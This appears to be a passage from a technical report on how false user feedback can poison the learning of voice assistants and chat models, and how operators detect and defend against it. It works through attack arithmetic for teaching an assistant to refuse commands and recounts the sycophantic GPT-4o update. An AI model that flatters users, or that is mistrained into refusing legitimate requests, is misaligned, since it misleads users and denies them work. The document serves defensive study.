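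Kachuee and colleagues warn that a new model may do worse on rare types of request while its average improves, and they checked each intent separately. In the live test, they aimed for each router to make the same choices as the existing one at least 90 per cent of the time within each intent. But an intent can cover many commands. If "close the greenhouse vents" made up 2 per cent of the requests to close something, the router could mishandle all of them and still meet the target. *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Self-Learning in Conversational AI Systems* acknowledges that the earlier method may not protect smaller segments of traffic well enough. Its experiments include a stricter target of 99 per cent for home automation.

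An assistant's behaviour can change for ordinary reasons, so a change is not suspicious in itself. Thousands of skills compete for requests, and developers add new ones every day. Requests about heating rise in autumn, and a new brand of thermostat may bring a new set of complaints. An operator who investigated every change would mostly find causes like these.

Operators can also miss gradual changes if they compare each policy only with the previous one. If ten successive updates each change 1 per cent of decisions, the last policy can differ from the original in up to 10 per cent of them. Kachuee and colleagues use a second model that copies current behaviour to keep routing stable. As the operator retrains this model, it gradually picks up the learned router's behaviour, including anything the router has learned from false feedback.

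### Quality measures built from the reward

An operator will usually test a new policy before release, but the test may rely on the same feedback used in training. Suppose the attackers in the heating example, who punish the correct response and praise refusals, supply 400 false ratings for every 1,000 honest ones on each response.

| Response | Average honest rating | Average of all ratings |
|---|---|---|
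| Carry out the command | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Decline | 0.10 | 0.36 |

A policy trained on these ratings learns to decline. If the operator tests it on a separate portion of the same log, the change looks like an improvement from 0.29 to 0.36, but for honest users it is a fall from 0.80 to 0.10. Testing on separate data can catch a policy that has memorised its training examples, but it misses this problem because both portions contain the false ratings.

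A live comparison, in which some customers get the new policy and others keep the old one, may not reveal the damage. If attackers provide the same share of the ratings in both groups, the new policy again scores 0.36 and the old one 0.29. The comparison would reveal the damage only if the attackers had stopped or their share had fallen far enough.

Kachuee and colleagues used the same reward to train the router, predict its performance and measure that performance in live use. The predictions had a correlation of 0.89 with the live results, where 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that the predictions work, but it can't show whether the reward reflects what customers want, because the predictions and the live results are both based on that reward.

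The live test of Alexa by Park and colleagues had the same weakness, but they also included an independent check. The same software detected dissatisfied customers, provided labels for training, and scored the result. In a live comparison on more than 100 million requests, the new version cut the rate of apparent failures, as measured by that software, from 72.9 to 42.2 per cent among requests that the two versions handled differently. Separately, human annotators compared the two versions' interpretations of 2,000 such requests. They judged the new one better in 367 cases, worse in 196 and equally good or bad in 1,412, and could not decide on the other 25.

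The annotators also favoured the new version, though less strongly. The two results aren't directly comparable, because they come from different samples and the annotators judged interpretations rather than customers' reactions. But false complaints could not easily alter the annotators' judgments. The new version handled 14 of the 200 smart-home requests in their sample better and 10 worse, but the sample was too small to protect rare commands, since a fault in one might not have appeared in it at all.

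### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered a similar problem by accident when it updated GPT-4o, a language model then used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI published two explanations within a few days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the changes in more detail. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the use of memory and included newer data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment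 was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The tests before release gave little warning. Offline evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. In a live comparison, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such comparisons partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the test shared some of the kind of feedback used in the new reward. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a more flattering model will score well on both the reward and the live comparison.

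None of the tests before release specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable figures over these impressions and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night, to reduce the harm quickly, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

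The users who supplied the ratings were not trying to damage the model, so the episode is evidence of a gap in monitoring, not of how likely an attacker is to succeed. The problem was discovered quickly, but an operator might take longer to notice mistraining that affects a single household command. The update changed the tone of conversations for a huge number of people, many of whom could recognise the problem from one reply. A wrong response to one command would affect far fewer people, and each might take it for an ordinary mistake.

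### Finding the cause afterwards

Once an operator knows that a policy is responding wrongly, four kinds of evidence can help distinguish an attack from honest dissatisfaction or an engineering error.

| Evidence | Attack | Honest dissatisfaction | Engineering error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the ratings | A few accounts, or many that behave alike | Many unrelated accounts | Accounts that received the faulty software |
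| Timing | Suspicious ratings precede the wrong response | Complaints follow a change in users' needs or expectations | Complaints begin after a software change |
| Concentration | One command or phrase | Whatever users dislike | Whatever the faulty component handles |
| Retraining without the suspect ratings | The wrong response disappears | A response that users disliked returns | The wrong response usually remains |

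These are only tendencies. Angry customers, for instance, can organise a campaign of sincere complaints that may look just like an attack. Each kind of evidence also requires the operator to keep data it might otherwise delete.

The operator has to store an account or device identifier with every reward to examine where the ratings came from. Park and colleagues used de-identified data. *Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Self-Learning in Conversational AI Systems* also used de-identified data, to comply with Amazon's privacy guidelines. If de-identification removes every link to an account, nobody can later tell whether 350 complaints came from 350 households or from one. A random code for each account would let the operator count accounts without storing names, but it would also link a household's requests into a long record that someone might use to work out who lives there.

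A user's account identifies a device, not the person who spoke. Bispham points out that attacks by sound can be hard to trace, especially if the victim doesn't hear them. If malware plays false complaints through a computer near the assistant, they will appear under the victim's account. Comparing voices might expose this, but the operator would have to keep recordings or voiceprints, which are more sensitive than transcripts. Synthetic speech that imitates the victim could still defeat the comparison.

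To trace a problem by its timing, the operator needs to know when each dialogue took place and which version of each component handled it. Unlike the version numbers, the times reveal personal information, because commands for lights and heating show when people get up, leave home and go to bed. Rounding the times to the nearest day would protect privacy better, but the operator might then be unable to distinguish the effects of an attack from those of a software release a few hours later.

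Several overlapping errors can also make the timing hard to interpret. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that its quality had fallen. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), each change affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so users reported very different symptoms. The underlying model had not changed, so an operator who looked only for a corrupted policy would have missed the causes.

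Odd behaviour that is concentrated in one situation can be a strong clue to its cause. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and other creatures unusually often. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as common per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output. The reward signal for that personality had accidentally favoured creature metaphors. The concentration of mentions helped to locate the faulty reward, but it could not alone have shown whether the cause was an accident or an attack.

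An operator has to store the content of requests, or at least their intents and slots, to look for this pattern in a voice assistant. The privacy risk is greatest for rare commands. If only two households ask to close the greenhouse vents, that command's entry in a table of complaints describes those two households. Operators can protect people by leaving small groups out of their statistics, but this also hides the commands that attackers could corrupt with the fewest ratings.

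Investigators may also need to read or hear individual dialogues, as the developer did in the Japanese study. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) concerns three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's responses worse. Willison (2025), a software blogger, quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations had not captured the problems users reported. Anthropic's privacy controls also restricted engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback, which protected users but made the bugs harder to find. The same controls would hinder a search for false implicit feedback, which by definition users do not submit.

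The most direct test is to train one policy on all the data and another without the suspect ratings, keeping everything else the same. If only the first policy gives the wrong response, those ratings probably contributed to it. Results can vary with the random starting point, so the operator should repeat both runs from different starting points, and also try removing the same number of randomly chosen ratings. If the system uses a reward estimator or a fitted user simulator, the operator must also rebuild it without the suspect ratings, or the false feedback can still affect the second policy.

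This test requires an archive of the original dialogues, rewards and software, possibly going back several updates. It is the worst of the four for privacy if the training data includes recordings or full transcripts, because the operator must keep them long after training. An operator that honours users' requests to delete their history can no longer reproduce the original training exactly, and an attacker could make such a request as easily as anyone else.

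Operators may find the cause of a fault too late to keep it out of the next model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company removed the reward signal responsible for the goblin references and filtered creature words from the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and employees who tested it noticed the references immediately.

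## Defences and what they cost

An operator who can't reliably identify false feedback can still reduce its effect. Some defences remove suspicious conversations before training. Others change how the policy learns from rewards, or limit how much an update can change the assistant. All of them have drawbacks even when nobody is attacking, usually lost data, slower learning or extra computing.

### Signs of an insincere speaker

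Bispham proposes that the dialogue manager look for unnatural conversations and keep them out of its training. One sign is a discontinuous turn, an utterance that doesn't follow from the previous one, and another is a deceptive style. Bispham cites research claiming that deceitful online conversations differ in style from honest ones, and that the difference also shows in the deceived person's words, because people unconsciously imitate each other. An assistant that builds its replies from fixed templates wouldn't imitate anyone, so this evidence could come only from the attacker's words.

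A speaker who never adapts to the machine might also be suspicious. People talk differently to chatbots, so Bispham expects honest users to adjust to an assistant over time and an attacker's language to stay the same. She also suggests borrowing from research on detecting patterns of online grooming and radicalisation, in which one party tries to gain control over the other.

Bispham did not test any of these signs on mistraining, and fluent synthetic speech would make them less reliable. An attacker can use a language model to write turns that follow naturally from the assistant's replies and gradually become simpler, as an adapting person's might. Computer-generated feedback such as "No, I said up" also need not resemble the style of a human liar. Even with a human attacker, a command of four or five words contains little style to analyse. Checking for these signs would probably catch crude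 or careless attacks but miss well-prepared ones.

These checks would also flag some honest people. Someone who has said "turn off the heating" every night for a year shows no adaptation either. People whom the assistant often mishears may change the subject abruptly or start again, which would look like discontinuous turns.

For false alarms, Bispham suggests a spoken version of a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to tell people from programs. The assistant would ask a question that requires understanding language, and a correct answer would override the block. Language models can now answer ordinary comprehension questions, so this barrier is less plausible than it was in 2020. She also designed the challenge for blocked commands, which the user would notice. But if the operator silently leaves a conversation out of training, the user has no reason to object.

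### Judging accounts instead of single messages

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested filters on feedback from a mixture of helpful users and "trolls". They used the feedback to train a classifier to separate safe messages from unsafe ones. The researchers simulated the users and assigned each about ten messages written by paid workers. Half the users were helpers, who labelled every message correctly, and half were trolls, who gave the wrong label 80 per cent of the time in the main test. Each training set had only 200 messages, which made an otherwise easy task difficult.

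Most of the filters used the same first step. The researchers divided the training data into parts, trained a classifier on all but one part, and compared its predictions for the remaining part with the users' labels. They repeated this until they had checked every message. The filters then used the disagreements in different ways:

- The per-message filter discards each message whose label disagrees with the prediction.
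- The per-user filter discards everything from a user with too many disagreements.
- The combined filter removes the worst users, then the remaining messages that disagree.
- The weighted filter scores each message partly on its own label and partly on the same user's other labels.

The table gives the final classifier's error rate on 1,000 clean test messages, with safe and unsafe messages counting equally.

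| Filter | Helpers only | Trolls who reverse labels | Trolls who label disguised unsafe messages "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Per message | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Per user | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Combined | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Weighted | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of troll data | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Against trolls who reversed labels, the combined filter recovered most of the lost accuracy. It found 83 per cent of the troll examples, but only 54 per cent of what it discarded was troll data. Discarding good data did little harm here, since the error rate with no trolls present rose only from 4 to 5 per cent. The per-user filter did worse, partly because it also discarded the trolls' correct labels.

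The last type of troll submitted only unsafe messages worded to look harmless, and labelled them all safe. Every filter in the table gave a worse result than no filter. Ju and colleagues suggest that part of the problem is the lack of correctly labelled examples of such messages. A similar problem could arise with a rare household command, such as "close the greenhouse vents". If nearly all the feedback on that command is false, a classifier trained on it will tend to reproduce the false ratings, and the filter may discard the few honest ones.

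The researchers also tested two filters on 527 messages that members of the public had sent to BlenderBot 3, a later chatbot from Meta. The filter that considered a user's other messages again worked better than the one that judged each message separately. The public had not labelled these messages, so the experiment tested how well the filters detected bad messages rather than false feedback.

The results support using account histories against repeat offenders. They provide less evidence about whether this works against attackers who spread their feedback over many accounts and use each one only once or twice. The classifier could also often recognise an unsafe message from its wording, but a filter can't rely on the wording of a household command in the same way.

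### How much a filter raises the attacker's costs

In the earlier heating example, attackers needed 350 false ratings for every 1,000 honest ones on each response. Suppose a filter removes 90 per cent of false ratings and 1 per cent of honest ones. Of the 1,000 honest ratings, 990 remain, so the attackers need 0.35 × 990 = 346.5 false ratings to pass the filter. Only one in ten does, so they have to submit about 3,465.

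More generally, the filter multiplies the number of false ratings needed by

(1 − h) / (1 − f)

where *f* is the share of false ratings it removes and *h* is the share of honest ones. Here that is 0.99/0.1, or 9.9. The result depends heavily on *f*. If the attackers learn to disguise their conversations and the filter catches only half of them, the multiplier drops to 1.98 and they need 693.

The formula assumes that the filter removes honest praise and honest complaints equally often, but a filter that looks for suspicious complaints is more likely to remove honest complaints than honest praise. If every honest rating is either +1 or −1, the honest averages of 0.8 for carrying out the command and 0.1 for declining mean that 10 per cent of people complain about the first response and 45 per cent about the second. The complaints about declining teach the assistant not to decline.

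| Honest ratings that the filter removes | False ratings needed per 1,000 honest ones |
|---|---|
| No filter | 350 |
| 1% of all ratings | 3,465 |
| 20% of complaints | about 3,010 |
| 50% of complaints | about 2,150 |
| 90% of complaints | about 570 |

In every row except the first, the filter still removes 90 per cent of the false ratings. In the last row it can't distinguish honest complaints from false ones, and most of its benefit disappears. The honest averages become 0.98 and 0.85, so the value gap shrinks from 0.7 to 0.13 before the attackers do anything. If the filter removed every honest complaint, both averages would be 1 and the assistant couldn't learn from the ratings which response was right. An operator should therefore measure how many honest complaints a filter removes, as well as its overall rate of false alarms.

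*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary guide to machine-learning security from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reviews methods for removing poisoned data before training. Against backdoors, these methods work better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of the data, but less well when the attack is stealthy.

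### Correcting for a known error rate

Instead of removing false rewards, an operator can try to cancel their average effect. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, assume that the learner sees a distorted reward and that the operator knows how often each true reward turns into each false one. For a reward with two values, *r*₊ for success and *r*₋ for failure, this takes two error rates. The rate *e*₊ is the chance that a success looks like a failure, and *e*₋ is the chance that a failure looks like a success. The learner then replaces each observed reward with a corrected one:

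after an apparent success: [(1 − e₋)r₊ − e₊r₋] / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

after an apparent failure: [(1 − e₊)r₋ − e₋r₊] / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

In the Cambridge telephone trial, callers rated 6 per cent of completed assignments as failures and 57 per cent of uncompleted ones as successes. If success is worth 20 points and failure 0, the formulas give 23.2 points for a rating of success and −30.8 for a rating of failure. The dialogue manager then receives an average of 0.94 × 23.2 − 0.06 × 30.8 = 20 points for a completed assignment and 0 for an uncompleted one. This restores the full 20-point difference, which the callers' mistakes had cut to 7.4.

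Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with corrected rewards still converges to the best policy, given the usual conditions on its learning rate. However, the corrected rewards vary more than the true ones, so learning takes longer. The proven upper limit on the data needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − e₊ − e₋)², which is about 7.3 in this example. The method fails as the two error rates approach a total of 1, because the observed reward then carries almost no information about the true one.

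Correcting for errors that don't exist also distorts the policy. If callers stopped making mistakes but the operator kept using the Cambridge rates, success would appear to be worth 54 points more than failure instead of 20. The one-point penalty for each turn would then matter less, so the assistant would ask for confirmation whenever its belief was below about 97 per cent, compared with 94 per cent under the true reward.

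In experiments on five Atari games with a standard learning algorithm, the method raised the average score by 84.6 per cent when 10 per cent of rewards were wrong and by 80.8 per cent when 30 per cent were. The errors followed a fixed pattern across the whole game, as the theory assumes. An attacker who targets one command violates that assumption. A few hundred false ratings among a million barely change the overall error rate, so the correction would be tiny, even though most of the ratings on the targeted command might be false. The operator could estimate a separate error rate for each command, but would need to know which ratings were false.

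Wang and colleagues estimate unknown error rates by inferring the true reward from repeated observations of the same situation and action. This works only if the true reward is the same each time. In dialogue it varies, because two people who appear to have said the same thing may want different results. Attackers who supplied most of the observations could also make the false reward look like the true one. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the approach to rewards on a continuous scale and to errors that change which policy looks best, but it still describes the errors with a table of probabilities.

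### Looking for traces of a minimal attack

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, instead assume an attacker who knows the task, can edit every reward, and makes the smallest total change that gives the target policy a chosen lead over all others. Such an attack leaves a trace because any action the attacker had to make look worse ends up behind by exactly that lead.

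In the heating example, the true values are 0.8 for carrying out the command and 0.1 for declining. An attacker who wants declining to lead by 0.1 changes them to 0.4 and 0.5. The defender sees only the changed values and knows that an attacker may have produced them. If one did, the true value of carrying out the command could be higher than 0.4 by any amount, and the true value of declining would be lower than 0.5 by the same amount. The policy with the best worst case is to choose each response half the time. It averages 0.45 whatever the amount was, compared with 0.1 for the poisoned policy and 0.8 for the best one.

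The general guarantee is that the defended policy performs at least as well under the true rewards as it appears to under the poisoned ones. This is useful because an operator can calculate only its performance under the poisoned rewards. But the defender has to guess an upper limit on the attacker's lead. If the guess is too low, the defence has no effect and the assistant adopts the poisoned policy. An attacker who knows the limit can exceed it by making larger changes.

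If the guessed limit is high, the defence may lower the assistant's average rating even when nobody has attacked. Suppose honest ratings average 0.5 for declining and 0.4 for acting. With a limit of 0.1 or more, the defence chooses between them at random and averages 0.45, instead of the 0.5 it would get by always declining. When the best action leads by more than the limit, the defence leaves the policy unchanged, so the average rating doesn't fall.

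Banihashem and colleagues tested the method on small simulated tasks, including one with 9 states and one with 18. It improved on the poisoned policy as long as the assumed limit was high enough. Random noise added after the attack made the defence less effective, because it hid the exact gaps that the defence is designed to detect. Averages of customers' ratings are always noisy. Callers who submit extreme ratings don't make the smallest possible change, so the guarantee protects better against a careful insider than against a crowd of false complainers. A household also might not accept an assistant that obeys half the time.

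### Certified limits for stored conversations

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack below a certain size can do more than a stated amount of harm, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

To prove that a limited number of false conversations can't change a decision, developers can divide the stored conversations into separate parts, train a policy on each, and let the policies vote. Suppose 40 of 50 policies vote to carry out a command and 10 vote to decline. Each false conversation affects only the part that contains it, so attackers would have to corrupt at least 15 parts to produce a tie. Up to 14 false conversations therefore can't change the decision, whatever they contain. The proof has to assume that a single false conversation ruins its whole part, so the number it can guarantee against is usually small. The defence also makes learning harder, because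 each policy trains on only a fiftieth of the data. If honest users have rated "close the greenhouse vents" 20 times, at least 30 of the 50 policies have no example of it.

In *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier method of this kind called COPA. It works only with a fixed set of actions and in tasks without randomness, so it doesn't suit conversations with unpredictable people. Their own method removes both restrictions by using differential privacy, a technique developed to stop a trained model from revealing who is in its data. Training adds a measured amount of random noise, so that no single record, such as a false conversation, can change the resulting policy much.

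The method can certify two things. An action-level certificate says that in a given situation, up to *r* changes to the data would not alter the chosen action. A policy-level certificate gives a minimum for the expected return. If returns lie between 0 and *b*, the minimum is

J_poisoned ≥ e^−ε (J_clean − bδ)

Here J_clean is the expected return after training on clean data, and ε and δ measure the effect that *r* changes could have on the noisy training. More changes mean a larger ε and a weaker guarantee. If the clean policy earns 16 points, ε is 0.69 and δ is negligible, the poisoned policy is guaranteed to earn at least about 8 points on average.

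The changes can be single turns or whole conversations, and they include additions, the only change a caller can make. The definitions start from a clean collection, which an operator may not have. But if a certificate shows that no 20 changes could alter an action, then removing 20 false conversations already in the collection would not alter it either.

In their experiments, Liu and colleagues could guarantee at least half of normal performance with up to 7 per cent of the training data poisoned, compared with 0.008 per cent for COPA. This is a large improvement, but losing half of normal performance would still be unacceptable for a commercial assistant. Average performance is also a poor measure of how the assistant handles rare commands. The action-level certificate is more relevant to these commands, but it is likely to be weak for any command with few examples.

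The noise can make the policy perform worse even without an attack. Vassilev and colleagues warn that models trained with differential privacy may be less accurate than ordinary ones. The certificate doesn't include this loss, because J_clean is already the return of the noisy policy. The operator also has to train many copies of the policy, although it can do so in parallel.

### Controls on who supplies the data

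Vassilev and colleagues separate attacks that damage a model generally from attacks on selected cases. General attacks usually show up in standard performance figures, though the researchers would rather stop them before training than find them in testing or use. They call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against, and cite a proof that some attacks on a small group of similar cases can't be prevented. The amount of poisoned data needed for such an attack is proportional to the size of the group, and requests for a rarely used command form a small group.

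The recommended defences are to restrict access to training data, check and clean it, and keep verifiable records of its origin and any changes. These measures are suited to stopping an insider who edits stored rewards. They do less against a caller who makes a false complaint, because the recording of the call is genuine. Its recorded origin would be correct, and nobody would have altered it.

An operator can limit how much feedback any one account contributes. If 20 households have each rated the greenhouse command once, allowing one rating per account for each response means that attackers need eight accounts instead of one. But if the 20 ratings came from two households that use the command often, the limit leaves only two honest ratings, and one attacking account is enough. Limits therefore work best for commands that many people use, which were already the hardest to attack.

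Another option is to ignore feedback on a command until it has come from enough separate accounts, as Alexa's query rewriter did with uncommon phrases. Attackers then have to create or hijack more accounts, but the assistant doesn't learn from honest users' feedback on rare commands.

### Limits on each update

*Constrained Policy Optimization for Controlled Self-Learning in Conversational AI Systems* limits how far each new version of a skill router can depart from the current one, with a separate limit for each type of request. It measures the similarity of the two versions on a request as

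1 − ½ Σ |π_new(a | x) − π_old(a | x)|

where the sum runs over all the available choices. If the old router chose one skill 98 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent, and the new one chooses them 90 and 10 per cent of the time, the similarity is 0.92.

In one configuration, Amazon's researchers required at least 99 per cent similarity for home automation, shopping and notifications. They let the router change more where mistakes matter less, setting a range of 90 to 97 per cent for music and 80 to 95 per cent for general knowledge. Training penalises the router for going outside its range, and a second learning process adjusts the size of the penalty.

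The constraint reduced performance only slightly. On logged data, a limit of 99 per cent for all requests lowered the estimated reward from 89.45 to 88.94 per cent and cut violations of the limit by 76 per cent. In a week-long live test on about 6 million customers, the new router made the same choices as the existing one 99.1 per cent of the time, and its reward was 0.19 per cent higher. Training took two to three times as much computing, and experts had to choose the limits by hand.

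The researchers wanted to prevent accidental disruption and did not test the method against attackers. Its penalty should slow a false change to heating commands, but a large enough false reward could outweigh it, and small permitted changes can add up over many updates. The operator could reduce this drift by also comparing each version with an older one it trusts.

The same limit also slows legitimate improvements and repairs. If repairing a mistrained router means changing 5 per cent of its home-automation choices, a limit of 1 per cent per weekly update would spread the repair over at least five weeks. To repair it faster, the operator would have to recognise that the current behaviour is wrong and then suspend the limit.

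### Fixed rules and trusted tests

Rules outside the learning process can restrict risky actions no matter how much false feedback the policy receives. An operator could cap the temperature a voice command can set, or require a PIN to unlock a door and confirmation before the assistant switches off a freezer.

The main drawback of confirmation rules is inconvenience. Under the standard task reward, a rule that always requires confirmation loses 0.6 points each time the assistant is already 97 per cent sure of the command. The extra step is worthwhile for unlocking a door but irritating for dimming a lamp. Such rules also don't stop attackers from teaching the assistant to refuse commands. To prevent that, the operator would need a rule requiring the assistant to carry out certain commands when it hears them clearly.

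The operator can look for other changes by testing each new policy on dialogues that customers can't influence. Staff or paid speakers record the requests and specify the right responses. If an attack has made the assistant mishandle a command every time, one test of that command will reveal it. If the assistant fails only one time in ten, the operator needs 29 tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure. For 1,000 commands that means 29,000 dialogues per update, which is practical if a program can check the responses but expensive if people have to. The tests will also miss a backdoor unless they include its trigger.

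Trusted tests can also help filter the training data. Vassilev and colleagues describe a method that checks whether adding an example makes a model less accurate and excludes the example if it does. Repeating this for every conversation would take an enormous amount of computing, and a single false rating rarely changes anything by itself. Testing all the feedback from a group of similar accounts together would make more sense. This filtering works only for commands the trusted tests cover.

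### Staged release and rollback

An operator can give a new policy to a small share of customers first and extend it to the rest if nothing goes wrong. This limits how many people a bad policy affects but is a poor way to find faults in rare commands. In a system with 1,000,000 dialogues a week, a release to 1 per cent of traffic covers 10,000. A command that makes up one request in 1,000 would come up about ten times, and one that customers use 20 times a week in total would probably not come up at all. A longer trial would help, but customers would wait longer for real improvements. The operator also has to judge the trial by trusted tests or human review, since attackers may be rating the new policy too.

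If a fault gets through, the operator can return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. To do this, it has to keep old policies working, along with compatible versions of the speech recogniser and other components. Returning to a version from four weeks ago also discards whatever the system learned from honest feedback since then.

Restoring the old policy doesn't remove the false conversations from storage, so the fault can return when the operator retrains. If the operator knows which command is affected, they can instead set its response by hand and stop the assistant from learning from feedback on that command. The rest of the assistant can keep improving while engineers look for the false data.
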